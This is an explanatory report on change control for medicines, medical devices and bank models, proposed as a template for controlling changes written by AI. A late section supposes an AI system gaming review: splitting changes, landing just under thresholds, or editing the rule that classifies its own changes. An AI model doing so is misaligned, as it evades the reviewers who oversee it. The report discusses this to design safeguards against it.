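# Change control in drug manufacturing, medical devices and banking as a model for changes made by AI

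## What change control is and what three industries require

Change control is a formal procedure in which a company describes, assesses, approves, tests and records a proposed change before it takes effect. Makers of medicines and medical devices have used it for decades, and large banks apply a related discipline to the statistical models they use to lend money and measure risk. The procedure leaves a written record of the proposed change, the reason for it, what else it might affect, the test results and who approved it. AI systems now also write changes to software, models and the pipelines that train models, and keeping the same kind of record is one possible way to control those changes.

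### A change to a drying temperature

Suppose a tablet maker dries its damp granules at 50 °C before pressing them into tablets. The production manager wants to raise the temperature to 60 °C because the dryer slows the rest of the production line. Before anyone changes the setting, the manager opens a numbered, dated change request and records the current temperature, the proposed one and the reason for the change.

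Colleagues then work out what else the extra ten degrees could affect. Hotter air leaves less moisture in the granules, and drier granules may press into tablets that crumble or that dissolve at a different rate in the stomach. Heat may break down some of the active ingredient. The engineers may never have tested the dryer at 60 °C. The factory instructions give the old temperature, and the licence to sell the drug may give it too. If it does, the company has to tell a regulator about the change and may need approval first. Colleagues record each of these points, along with what to test and who will test it.

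The company next makes a few trial batches at 60 °C and compares them with limits set beforehand. The quality unit, an internal group that can approve or reject procedures, specifications and batches, reviews the results and decides whether to approve the change. If it does, the company reissues the instructions, retrains the operators and sets a date for the change. Some months later, someone compares drying times, moisture readings and rejected batches with what the manager promised, then closes the file. The temperatures are made up, but a real file would have similar entries.

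### The validated state

The European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015) is part of the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally required quality rules for making medicines. Its glossary defines change control as a formal system in which qualified people from the relevant disciplines review any proposed or actual change that might affect the validated status of premises, equipment, systems or processes. The reviewers decide what the company needs to do "to ensure and document that the system is maintained in a validated state".

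A process is in a validated state when documented tests have shown that it works as intended. The tablet maker's tests covered granules dried at 50 °C. At 60 °C, the company relies on an argument that the new process is similar enough to the tested one. Change control requires someone to write down that argument and gather new evidence where it is weak.

Inspecting the tablets after changing the temperature can't replace change control, because most tests destroy the tablet. The company can test only a sample, and for the rest it relies on the process having run as it did when the tests succeeded. The US Food and Drug Administration takes the same view of medical devices. In the preamble to its main device rule, *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996), it wrote that their safety and effectiveness "cannot be proven by final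 inspection or testing".

The validated state can also cover a range of settings. If the tablet maker had shown at the outset that any temperature from 45 to 65 °C gives good tablets in combination with its other settings, and the regulator had approved that range, a move to 60 °C would not count as a change. Only a move outside the range would start the procedure. The European Commission calls such an approved region a design space.

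### The common sequence

Drug makers, device makers and banks use different words for the stages, and no one text sets them all out in this form, but the sequence is recognisably the same:

1. Proposal. Someone describes the present state and the change they want.
2. Triage. The company sorts the change by risk, which settles how much evidence it needs and whose approval.
3. Change justification and impact assessment. The justification gives the reasons: what prompted the change, what it should achieve and why the proposer chose this option. The impact assessment lists what else the change could affect and what the company must therefore test again.
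4. Evidence. The company runs the tests and files the results.
5. Approval. Named people accept or reject the change on the strength of the file.
6. Release. The change takes effect on a stated date, with new instructions and training where people need them.
7. Effectiveness check. Someone tests afterwards whether the change did what its justification promised.

The change control section of Annex 15, which is seven short paragraphs long, comes closest to the full list. A manufacturer should have written procedures for any planned change to a starting material, process, equipment, premises, test method, batch size or anything else that may affect product quality or reproducibility. Its assessors should consider the effect on product quality, documentation, validation, regulatory status, calibration and maintenance, to catch side effects early. Reviewers should look at the supporting data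 before "final approval". That wording allows for an earlier approval, and many companies do approve twice, once to permit the trial batches and once to release the change. The Commission asks for the last step, an effectiveness check, only "where appropriate".

The consequences of skipping change control depend on the industry. The American rules for drugs and devices are law. The EU texts on medicines are official guidance on how to comply with a directive, and inspectors hold companies to them. The American guidance for banks is advice.

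### Medicines

Section 211.100 of title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Written procedures; deviations* (2019), requires drug makers to have written procedures for production and process control. The relevant departments must draft, review and approve these procedures, "including any changes", and the quality control unit must then review and approve them as well. A neighbouring section, the eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, gives that unit the authority to approve or reject. Section 211.100 is part of a set of manufacturing rules that the FDA published in September 1978. It doesn't prescribe a form, risk categories or an effectiveness check. Companies developed those themselves, partly from later guidance.

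The same rule separates a change from a deviation. Its second paragraph, reproduced in FindLaw's *Written procedures; deviations* (2025), requires staff to follow the written procedures, document the work as they do it, and record and justify any departure. If a thermostat sticks and one batch dries at 60 °C, that is a deviation, which the company must explain afterwards. A manager's proposal to dry every future batch at 60 °C is a change, which the company must justify beforehand. Breaching either duty violates good manufacturing practice, and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act treats a drug made in violation of that practice as adulterated, even if nobody can find anything wrong with the tablets.

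A clause in Chapter 1 of the EU's GMP guide (European Commission, 2016) requires manufacturers to have arrangements for evaluating planned changes in advance and approving them before implementation. Manufacturers must also notify regulators or obtain their approval where the law requires it. Annex 15 gives the detail. The Commission first issued the annex in 2001, and the present version came into operation on 1 October 2015. The Commission describes it as guidance for interpreting the GMP principles laid down in two directives, and mostly uses "should" in the text. A manufacturer could in theory meet the relevant directive another way, but it would have to persuade an inspector, and inspectors work from these texts. PIC/S, a cooperation scheme among medicines inspectorates, quotes the Chapter 1 clause and the Annex 15 paragraphs side by side in its own document on change management.

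The EU is revising both Chapter 1 and Annex 15. The consultation on Chapter 1 closed on 3 December 2025, according to *Revision of EU-GMP Chapter 1 planned with Consultation Phase*, and the draft published by PIC/S keeps the clause on planned changes. Annex 15 is currently optional for companies that make active substances, the ingredients that give a medicine its effect. In mid-2018 regulators found nitrosamine impurities in sartans, and a later review attributed the problem partly to active substance makers knowing too little about their own processes and investigating quality problems inadequately. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept paper on the revision of the guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026) therefore proposes to make the annex, including its change control requirements, mandatory for these companies. The agency plans to release a draft for comment in December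 2026 and publish the final text in April 2028.

### Medical devices

The first American manufacturing rule for devices dates from 1978 and had no controls on design before production. Congress gave the FDA the power to add them in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, after the agency had studied recalls from October 1983 to September 1989. About 44 per cent of the quality problems behind those recalls came from design errors, and the FDA wrote in 1996 that adequate design controls "may" have prevented them. For software, the agency cited a second study, of recalls from 1983 to 1991, in which design-related errors accounted for over 90 per cent of failures, generally because the company had not validated the software before routine production. Neither figure shows that design controls would have prevented the faults.

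The resulting rule appeared in October 1996 and took effect in June 1997, though manufacturers had a further year's grace on the design requirements. The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), required a manufacturer to identify, document, review and approve every design change before implementing it, and to validate the change or, where verification was enough, to verify it. Verification confirms that the product meets a stated requirement, while validation shows that it serves its intended use. For example, the FDA said that a new way of sterilising a catheter needs validation, but a little more chromium in a steel surgical instrument may need only a chemical analysis. A parallel provision covered changes to production processes, the device maker's equivalent of the drying temperature.

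Several companies told the FDA that control over all design changes would inhibit innovation, and others wanted the duty to control changes to begin only when a design had moved into full-scale production. The FDA exempted the earliest sketches, but required control once the company had approved its design inputs, meaning the physical and performance requirements that the device had to meet. The agency argued that records of later changes form a history of the design, which investigators need when a device fails and which keeps the next team from repeating a mistake.

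That history went into the design history file, the record showing that the company had designed the device under the required controls. The FDA thought manufacturers needed the file to "exercise control over and be accountable for the design process". Signatures identified who was accountable. When a company changed a controlled document, for instance, its record had to include a description of the change, the documents affected, the approver's signature, the approval date and the date the change took effect, but not the reason for the change.

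On 2 February 2026 the Quality Management System Regulation replaced this rule. The FDA had published the new regulation two years earlier in *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024). Most of its substance comes from ISO 13485, the International Organization for Standardization's quality management standard for device makers. The FDA incorporated the 2016 edition by reference, which gives a privately published standard the force of law. Many manufacturers already had to satisfy both ISO 13485 and the old American rule, and the agency judged the two, taken as a whole, "substantially similar". It expected the change to save about $532 million a year, net of costs.

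Much of the older literature on design control cites section 820.30, which is now empty and marked "reserved" in the eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024). The duty has moved to section 820.10(c), which requires manufacturers of higher-risk devices, and of a few low-risk ones such as those that run on software, to follow clause 7.3 of ISO 13485. The counterpart to the old design history file is the design and development file under clause 7.3.10, which must contain or point to the records that show compliance with the design and development requirements. When some companies asked what would become of the old record types, the FDA replied that ISO 13485 "largely" requires manufacturers to document the same elements.

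As under the old rule, a device made in breach of the new rule is adulterated, and the FDA can act against the device and anyone responsible for the failure. Inspectors may now read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule shielded from them, according to the FDA's questions and answers, *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026). They may also look at records from before February 2026. If the ISO revises its standard, American law stays with the 2016 edition until the FDA amends the regulation.

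### Banks

Bank supervisors were concerned instead with models, which are quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A model can be wrong, or a bank can use a sound model for a purpose it does not fit. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed both risks in *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as supervisory letter SR 11-7 on 4 April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017.

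SR 11-7 was never a law, but supervisors used it when they assessed how a bank managed its models, and the Federal Reserve wrote of "supervisory expectations" with which banks should bring their policies into line. Banks were to state each model's purpose, test it, have people with no stake in the outcome validate it, and review it at least once a year. They were also to document it in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked and its limits. The guiding principle was effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force a change. This power differs somewhat from that of a drug company's quality unit, which can stop a change that somebody else wants. A bank's reviewers should also be able to bring about a change that the model's developers do not want.

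On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), citing supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The new guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. Under a footnote, they may still act where poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner who finds too little documentation for a changed credit model can therefore no longer fault the bank for departing from the guidance, and has to connect the poor documentation to one of those two outcomes.

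The agencies kept effective challenge, and they still describe validation before first use as the general practice. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Models no longer need a yearly review; the timing now depends on the model's purpose, its method, and how often and how much the bank changes it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they need not validate models annually. The passage on documentation is now only two sentences long and no longer mentions readers unfamiliar with the model. The guidance also does not cover generative and agentic AI. Banks may still do everything SR 11-7 asked, and large ones have fifteen years of procedures built around it, but supervisors will no longer press them to follow it for its own sake.

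### AI as the thing changed and AI as the author

People who write about AI and change control often mean one of two things. In the first, the AI is the thing being changed. A company that uses a model to inspect tablets or read scans wants to retrain it, and puts the retraining through change control as it would a new dryer. Regulators have given this case the most thought. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* (2025) sought comments on a draft Annex 22 to the EU's GMP guide, which would require change control for AI models, along with performance monitoring and, where necessary, human review. The basic procedure stays the same in this case, with one person proposing the change and other people checking it.

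In the second case, AI designs or writes the change, whatever is being changed. This report calls the result an AI-made change, whether or not a person approved it.

The result is an AI-made change, whether or not a person approved it. The two cases can occur together, as when one AI system rewrites the data a company uses to train another.

In April 2026 the FDA cited a drug manufacturer, Purolea Cosmetics Lab, for improper reliance on AI in meeting its GMP duties (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*). It was the first such citation, according to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026). The firm had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, the documents that a change to a drying temperature would alter. Inspectors found that it had shipped drugs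 without validating the process. According to the FDA's account, quoted by Axendia (2026), the firm replied that it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent "never told you it was required".

The FDA applied existing rules, section 211.100 and the section on the quality unit, and told the firm that an authorised person in that unit must review and approve whatever an AI produces. Purolea's quality unit was failing broadly, and the company had also failed to test its components for identity and purity, according to the law firm AGG's *Won't Get Fooled Again*. The case is therefore weak evidence about AI in a well-run company, but it does show that the FDA holds the firm and its reviewers responsible for what an AI produces.

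That answer settles who is to blame, but not a problem in the procedure itself. Change control developed when people wrote the proposals. When the production manager proposes 60 °C, a reviewer can ask why not 55, and the manager can describe the trial that prompted the figure, admit to a guess, or go back and check. The manager is also accountable for the answer, because colleagues will remember it and an inspector may read it. The written justification is in part a summary of reasons that a person already had and can defend. If an AI system proposed the figure, the reviewer can ask it the same question and will get a fluent reply, but the system writes that reply only when asked, and the reviewer cannot assume that it describes what produced the figure. Nor can anyone discipline the system if the reply turns out to be wrong. The person who signs therefore needs reasons to approve the change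 that do not depend on what the system says about it.

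## Deciding how much scrutiny a change needs

A tablet maker that investigated a new box design as thoroughly as a new drying temperature would soon run out of staff. Triage prevents this by matching the level of scrutiny to the change. In regulated industries, it often also determines whether a regulator learns of a change before or after it takes effect. But triage happens early, when the company knows least about the change. A change wrongly classified as minor gets lighter testing and quicker approval, so the later steps may never expose the mistake.

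### Medicines

The American rule for approved drugs, section 314.70, requires a maker to tell the FDA about every change to a condition in its approved application, beyond the variations the application already allows. The eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* sets out four routes, which depend on the change's potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency:

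- Prior-approval supplement. A change with substantial potential for harm needs FDA approval before the company sells any drug made with it. Examples are a new step in sterile processing and a switch from glass to plastic packaging that may affect impurities.
- 30-day notice. For a change with moderate potential for harm, the company may start selling 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless the agency replies that the change needs approval or that information is missing.
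- Immediate notice. The FDA lets some moderate changes take effect as soon as it receives the notice. Adding a test that gives more assurance of quality is one, and strengthening a warning on the label is another.
- Annual report. A change with minimal potential for harm goes into the next yearly report. Examples are removing a colouring and replacing a machine with one of the same design.

Even on the lightest route, the company must assess the effects before it distributes the drug.

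Raising the drying temperature from 50 to 60 °C needs no report if the approved application already covers both temperatures. If it allows only 50, the company has to judge the potential for harm, because the rule's examples do not mention drying temperatures. If the company provisionally chooses a 30-day notice, the trial batches might then contain a new breakdown product. The FDA recommends prior approval for a change that has harmed the product, whatever its usual category, according to Element's *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA*, a testing company's summary of the agency's guidance. The category would then depend on a laboratory result that the company did not have when it first classified the change.

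The European Union has three main categories of change, under Regulation 1234/2008 as amended from January 2025. A type II variation may significantly affect quality, safety or efficacy, and needs approval first. A type IA variation has little or no effect, so the company can make the change and report it afterwards. Type IB is for changes between these two. The company notifies the authority and can normally go ahead if it hears no objection within 30 days. A Commission list, revised with effect from January 2026, assigns common changes to a type and attaches conditions. A change that is not on the list is type IB by default, whereas an American company has to choose a category for it.

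### Medical devices

Many devices reach the American market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The maker needs a new 510(k) for a major change in intended use or for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) acknowledges that the agency and manufacturers sometimes interpret these words differently. An earlier draft in 2011 caused such an uproar that Congress ordered the FDA to withdraw it, according to the National Law Review.

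Under the 2017 guidance, which is not binding, the maker first considers whether the change is meant to improve safety or effectiveness significantly. If so, the maker probably needs a new 510(k), because a change that large could also harm patients. Otherwise the maker works through flowcharts for labelling, technology and materials. A new control mechanism, operating principle or type of energy usually requires a submission. For most other design changes, the maker considers whether the change significantly affects how people use the device, creates or significantly alters a risk, needs clinical data to evaluate, or produces unexpected test results.

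The companion guidance on software, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), treats every bug fix, patch and "tweak" as a design change. A change that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only restores the device to its cleared specification, will probably not need a new 510(k). For any other change, the manufacturer checks for new or altered risks of serious harm, new safeguards against such harm, and significant effects on clinical performance.

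For an endoscope, a tube for looking inside the body, widening the working channel by 1 mm is more likely to need a 510(k) than lengthening the whole instrument by 1 mm, because the channel's width matters more to safe operation. But if the FDA has already cleared versions 2 mm and 4 mm in diameter, a 3 mm version of the same length probably needs no submission.

A maker that decides against a submission keeps a record of its reasoning, known in the industry as a "letter to file". According to Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Deciding When to Submit a 510(k)*, an FDA investigator should be able to follow both the change and the reasons for not filing. The maker must still test and approve the change under its own quality system, but nobody outside the company has to read the letter before the changed device goes on sale.

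### Banks

American bank guidance classifies models by how material they are and leaves each bank to set its own policy for classifying changes to them. Under SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* reproduces, a model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Banks judge purpose by what the model is for, and models that help to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally rank higher. A bank may limit its work on an immaterial model to identifying it, monitoring it and watching for conditions that would make it material.

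The European Union sets numerical thresholds for changes to the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold against loans. The calculation starts from the risk-weighted exposure amount, which is the bank's lending adjusted for risk. A lower amount means less capital, so a bank has a financial reason to prefer models that produce one. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) requires the supervisor's permission for a change to a credit-risk model that cuts the amount by 1.5 per cent across the whole banking group, or by 15 per cent or more within the loans that the model rates. A cut of at least 5 per cent within those loans requires two months' notice. Banks report other changes afterwards, at least once a year. The regulation also lists types of change that need permission or notice regardless of their effect on the exposure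 amount.

Suppose a banking group has a risk-weighted exposure amount of €200 billion, of which €20 billion comes from mortgages rated by one model. A change to the model cuts the mortgage figure by €1.8 billion, which is 9 per cent of that figure and 0.9 per cent of the group's. The bank must give two months' notice but does not need permission, provided the change is not of a type that the regulation lists as material. A cut of €3.2 billion would cross both thresholds for permission.

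These thresholds cover credit risk. For market-risk models, the 2014 regulation also counts increases. A separate regulation for the newer alternative internal models entered into force on 3 November 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1311*, 2025).

The European Banking Authority wants to keep the credit-risk percentages but shorten the list of changes that always need permission. According to its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), so many changes needed permission that supervisors fell behind and banks had to wait to improve their models. A switch from a simple linear model to a neural network would still need permission even if the capital figure did not change. The draft needs the Commission's endorsement before it can become law.

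### Sorting by type, possible harm or measured effect

| | Regulator approves first | Company gives notice first | Company reports afterwards | Company keeps its own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines | Prior-approval supplement | 30-day or immediate notice | Annual report | Change within the approved range |
| EU medicines | Type II | Type IB | Type IA | Change within the approved range |
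| US devices under 510(k) | New 510(k) | None | None | Letter to file |
| EU credit-risk models | Material change | Two months' notice | Report at least yearly | None |
| US bank models | None | None | None | Bank's own policy |

These categories are based on three kinds of test, and most regimes combine them. Sorting changes by type is quick and leaves little to argue about, since it is clear whether a bank has switched to a neural network. But a list of types is based on the changes its writers had already seen. It can also include too many changes, which is the EBA's complaint about the current rules.

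Sorting changes by possible harm can handle a change that nobody foresaw, and it directs attention to the patient or the borrower. But it depends on judgement, and people can disagree in good faith about whether an effect is "significant". The probability of harm is particularly hard to estimate for software, because its faults are built in rather than random. Where a maker cannot estimate it, the FDA advises judging the risk by severity alone.

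A measured effect is the hardest to argue away, because someone else can repeat the calculation. But it covers only what the company measures. The European thresholds for credit models apply to reductions in the exposure amount, not to changes in accuracy. A revised mortgage model could rank borrowers much less accurately than before and still have a measured effect of zero if the total exposure amount stayed the same. The EBA's draft would partly fix this by requiring permission for changes that fundamentally alter how a model ranks or groups borrowers, though each bank would define "fundamentally" for itself.

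Measurements also come late, so the FDA lets a test result raise a device change's category but not lower it. If a test gives an unexpected result, the manufacturer must reconsider a decision not to file a 510(k). A change that could significantly affect safety needs a 510(k) even if every routine test goes well. This asymmetry seems right, because the tests may have missed the problem that made the change risky.

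### How companies end up in the wrong category

In all these regimes, the company that wants the change classifies it, at least at first. A higher category brings more expense and delay, and the people who would bear them often know the most about the change. Several regimes give someone else a chance to object. The FDA has 30 days to move a drug change up to prior approval, and European bank supervisors have two months to challenge a notified model change. The EBA would also have a bank's internal validation team check the category. A letter to file gets no outside check unless an inspector later asks for it.

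Companies can also split a large change into small ones. In the mortgage example, four successive cuts of 4.5 per cent would each stay below the 5 per cent threshold for advance notice. Together they would reduce the mortgage figure by nearly 17 per cent and the group's total by about 1.7 per cent, and either reduction would be enough to require permission. The 2014 regulation forbids splitting one material change into several smaller ones and requires banks to choose the highest category when in doubt, but it doesn't define "one change". The EBA's draft would count modifications of the same nature as one change, along with any modifications made at the same time. A bank could still split a change that takes more than a year to introduce, if it notified the supervisor of its plan.

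Small changes can add up without anyone intending to evade a rule. An engineer adjusts a seal this year, a colleague changes the adhesive the next, and each compares the new version with the one before. Under the FDA's device guidance, a maker should instead compare each changed device with the version in its most recently cleared 510(k), and file a new 510(k) when the combined effect of the changes is large enough. The European bank regulation measures each change from the position just before it, so the starting point moves. Even under the EBA's draft, a series of different modifications made at different times might not be added together. Section 314.70 requires drug companies to list all the changes in a supplement or annual report, but contains no test of their combined effect.

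### The Olympus duodenoscope

A duodenoscope is a flexible, lighted tube that doctors pass through the mouth to treat problems in the bile and pancreatic ducts. Hospitals clean it and reuse it on other patients. Doctors position their instruments with a small lever at its tip, called the elevator, which they move with a wire. The channel for the wire was open in older models, but Olympus sealed it in the TJF-Q180V, which it began selling in the United States in 2010.

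The sealed channel was meant to reduce the risk of infection by keeping patients' fluids out, according to the law firm Schmidt Law. Olympus said it did not believe the redesign needed a new application. RAPS's *Senate Investigation Blames Superbug Outbreaks* reports that Fujifilm also moved to a closed channel without filing a 510(k). But fluid could leak past the seal, and the FDA later warned that "the sealed area cannot be cleaned and disinfected between uses".

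In early 2012, the scope infected about 22 patients at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, according to the Justice Department's *Olympus Medical Systems Corporation, Former Senior Executive Plead Guilty*. A US Senate investigation put the number at 30. Its report, published in January 2016, linked closed-channel duodenoscopes from all makers to infections in at least 250 patients worldwide between 2012 and early 2015.

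The FDA eventually disagreed with Olympus about the 510(k), and the company applied for clearance in 2014 while the scope stayed on sale. The agency cleared a redesigned version with new labelling in January 2016, as Olympus prepared to replace the old scopes (Citeline, *FDA Clears Redesigned Olympus Duodenoscope As Olympus Readies To Replace Old Scopes*). The recall to fit the new elevator covered 4,436 scopes, according to RecallCheck.

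Olympus pleaded guilty in December 2018 to a different failing, which was not filing required reports about the European infections of 2012 and 2013. The penalty was an $80 million fine and a $5 million forfeiture, according to *Statement from Jeff Shuren, M.D., J.D*, by the then head of the FDA's device centre.

A 510(k) in 2010 would have given FDA reviewers a chance to ask for proof that hospitals could clean the sealed scope, but it is less clear that they would have kept the scope off the market. The Senate report recommended giving the agency stronger authority to refuse submissions with weak cleaning data, which suggests that a refusal would have been difficult. The cleaning problem also continued after the redesign. Shuren reported that, in interim 2018 results from studies of all three makers' scopes, up to 3 per cent of properly collected samples still carried high-concern bacteria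 such as *E. coli* after cleaning. By then, infection reports had fallen 62 per cent from their 2015 peak.

Olympus would probably have had to submit the sealed channel to the FDA under the opening question in the agency's 2017 guidance, which concerns the intent of a change, because the company meant the seal to reduce infections. That question works only if the maker is honest about its intentions. A company that said the same seal was meant to reduce the flushing hospital staff had to do could have answered no and moved on to the flowcharts.

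### When an AI system classifies its own change

An AI system that writes a change can also classify its risk. If the system has misunderstood the code, it will probably misjudge the risk too, so its classification is not an independent check.

AI also makes splitting and accumulation easier. A person who divides one change into ten has to prepare ten requests, which an AI system can do in minutes. If developers train or instruct a system to get changes released, it may settle on whatever passes with the least review, such as a model revision that cuts the exposure amount by 4.9 per cent, even if no one intends to evade scrutiny.

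A company can reduce its dependence on the author by having a separate program work out the category from facts such as these:

- Which components the change touches, and whether they appear on a list of sensitive ones, such as dose calculations, access permissions or safety monitoring.
- Whether it removes a test or loosens a limit. There are precedents for treating this more strictly than tightening: the FDA allows an added drug test on immediate notice, and the EBA's draft requires advance notice when a bank makes its validation more lenient but not when it makes it stricter.
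- Whether any setting leaves its approved range.
- Whether the type of model or the source of its data has changed.
- How far the outputs on a fixed set of cases have moved since the last version that a person approved. Measuring from that version, as the FDA does with cleared devices, catches a series of small changes as well as a single large one.

People can rate in advance how badly an error in each component could hurt a patient or a borrower, which a program cannot work out from the code. The FDA advises judging some software risks on severity alone, which makes the rating easier because nobody has to estimate how likely each new change is to fail. The ratings will still miss some effects. The FDA warns that routine code maintenance can change how a device works in unexpected ways, especially where the software has no clear internal boundaries. A fixed set of test cases will also miss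 some problems. For example, a test of how well the Olympus scope moved instruments would not have detected bacteria behind the seal.

The computed category should therefore be a minimum, which the AI system or a reviewer can raise but the system cannot lower. The company also has to prevent the system from editing the sorting program, the list of sensitive components and the test cases, and send any proposed change to them to a person. Otherwise the system could lower the category of its next change by editing the rule that assigns it.

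## Writing the justification and the impact assessment

Once a company has sorted a change by risk, someone has to write down why the change is worth making and what else it could affect. The most detailed list of what this record should contain is in PIC/S's *How to Evaluate and Demonstrate the Effectiveness of a Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2021), a checklist by and for inspectors who judge how well a drug company manages change. It adds no legal requirements, but PIC/S suggests that manufacturers also use it when they write their own procedures.

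### The entries in a good record

A record opens with the trigger for the change and the evidence for it. In the drying example, the production manager wants to raise the temperature from 50 to 60 °C because the dryer slows the line. The evidence could be a log showing that the tablet press stood idle for 11 hours last month for lack of granules. A reviewer can then check whether the change addresses the problem. If most of those hours fell on days when the dryer's operator was absent, hotter air will not help much. Other common triggers are new equipment, a new supplier, a run of complaints and a new regulation.

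The manager next states the objective, scope, expected outcome and benefits. The objective might be to cut drying time from 90 minutes to 70. If the scope is one product on one dryer, a colleague who later wants to dry a different product at 60 °C can't rely on this approval. The benefit might be two extra batches a week. Whatever the benefit, PIC/S says that a change should at least maintain product quality and patient safety, and should not make the process more variable.

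The record should also cover effects on other products, processes, systems and sites. If a second product shares the dryer, an operator who forgets to reset the temperature could overheat that product. The record should also cover interactions with other open changes. If the purchasing department has proposed a finer filler that dries faster, each team may have run its trials under the other's old conditions. Both proposals could then pass, yet leave the granules too dry when combined. PIC/S therefore expects companies to manage the collective effect of changes that are open at the same time.

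The switch itself carries risks. For a few weeks the factory may have instructions for both temperatures in circulation. If the change corrects a fault, patients remain exposed to it until the change is in place, so the company may need an interim control, such as testing more samples from each batch.

The company should decide before the trials what results it will accept. For example, it might require granule moisture between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent in every sample from three trial batches. If one sample then measures 1.3 per cent, the change has failed the test and someone has to address the failure in writing. Without a set limit, that person could have called 1.3 per cent close enough. PIC/S wants companies to set the criteria for judging the change after release at this stage as well.

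Companies should also keep a record of why they rejected a proposal, especially when it would have reduced a hazard. If a technician suggests a moisture sensor for the dryer and the company refuses because of the cost, it should record that reason and how it will manage the remaining risk. Without that record, the next technician won't know whether anyone considered the idea, and an investigator can't tell whether the company knew about the hazard.

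### Looking for side effects

Each area that the European Commission lists in paragraph 11.4 of Annex 15 leads to a concrete question about the dryer:

- Product quality. Do the tablets still dissolve at the same rate and keep for as long?
- The quality system. Staff now report any reading above 55 °C as a deviation. What should the new limit be?
- Documentation. Which instructions, batch forms and training materials give the old temperature?
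- Validation. Hotter residue may stick harder to the dryer. Does the cleaning method still work?
- Regulatory status. Does the licence allow 60 °C?
- Calibration. Did technicians check the thermometer near 60 °C, or only near 50?
- Maintenance. Will hotter air wear out the seals and filters sooner?
- Any other system. Can the ventilation remove the extra heat?

Few people could answer all of these questions. The person who knows how the tablets dissolve may never have seen the thermometer's calibration record, so PIC/S wants experts from the relevant departments to help develop and approve the proposal.

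For medical devices, the corresponding questions come from clause 7.3.9 of ISO 13485. ComplianceQuest, which sells quality-management software, has turned them into a checklist. The manufacturer determines how significant the change is for the device's function, performance, usability, safety and intended use, and for the applicable regulations. It then assesses the effects on key components, on devices in production or already delivered, and on its earlier risk analysis. According to Greenlight Guru's *Definitive Guide to Change Management & Change Control for Medical Devices*, the manufacturer must test and approve the change before implementing it, as the old American rule also required.

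Devices already delivered need attention because they can stay in use for years, and a hospital may run the old and new versions side by side with the same staff. By contrast, tablets dried at 50 °C are unaffected when the factory moves to 60 °C, and patients soon use them up. The consultancy Johner Institute notes that under European device law, a new intended use counts as a design change even if the product stays the same.

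### Why banks justify the whole model

A drug or device company mostly has to justify the difference between the old version and the new one. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve asked banks for the reasoning behind the whole model, with evidence for its theory, key assumptions, data and calculations. Reviewers were to return to that evidence whenever a bank changed the model materially. For example, if a mortgage model has always ignored how long borrowers have been in their jobs, a file that covers only a change to its interest-rate data would not mention job tenure. A bank reviewer working under SR 11-7 could still ask why the developers left it out.

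The Federal Reserve also called comparison with alternative theories and approaches "a fundamental component of a sound modeling process". The PIC/S checklist has no entry for such a comparison, so a production manager could complete it without explaining why 60 °C is better than 55 °C.

When a bank adjusted an existing model, the Federal Reserve wanted it to test the old and new versions against actual outcomes. If the new version did no better, it probably needed more work before it replaced the old one. The agency was also wary of claims that a model was conservative, meaning that it erred on the side of caution, and wanted banks to define and measure that conservatism. A developer who called default estimates cautious would have to show, for example, that they had exceeded actual defaults by a stated margin.

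SR 26-2 is looser. It still describes a review of conceptual soundness, which covers a model's design, key choices, assumptions and data, but comparing alternatives is now one of several things that testing "may include". The Federal Reserve also accepts that examining the theory is impractical for some models. For these, it suggests interpretability measures, which estimate which inputs drive a model's output, or benchmarking, which compares the output with that of another model.

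These methods suit a neural network, whose thousands of learned weights do not form a theory that a reviewer could check. However, the methods provide weaker evidence. Two mortgage models, for example, may agree because both learned from the same years of rising house prices. In 2011 the Federal Reserve warned that a close match with a benchmark could give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

### How formal the risk assessment should be

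Drug regulators share a guideline on assessing risk, Q9, agreed through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The revised version is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023). When the FDA (2023) announced the American edition, it listed the problems behind the revision, including confusion about what counts as a formal assessment and high levels of subjectivity.

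Under the guideline, an assessment should be more formal the more uncertain, important and complex the decision is. For the most formal assessments, a team from several departments uses recognised tools, perhaps with an experienced facilitator, and writes a separate report. For the least formal, one person may record a judgement on the change form. For familiar matters, a company can follow a standing rule without making a new assessment. PIC/S similarly accepts an impact assessment alone for some simple, low-risk changes.

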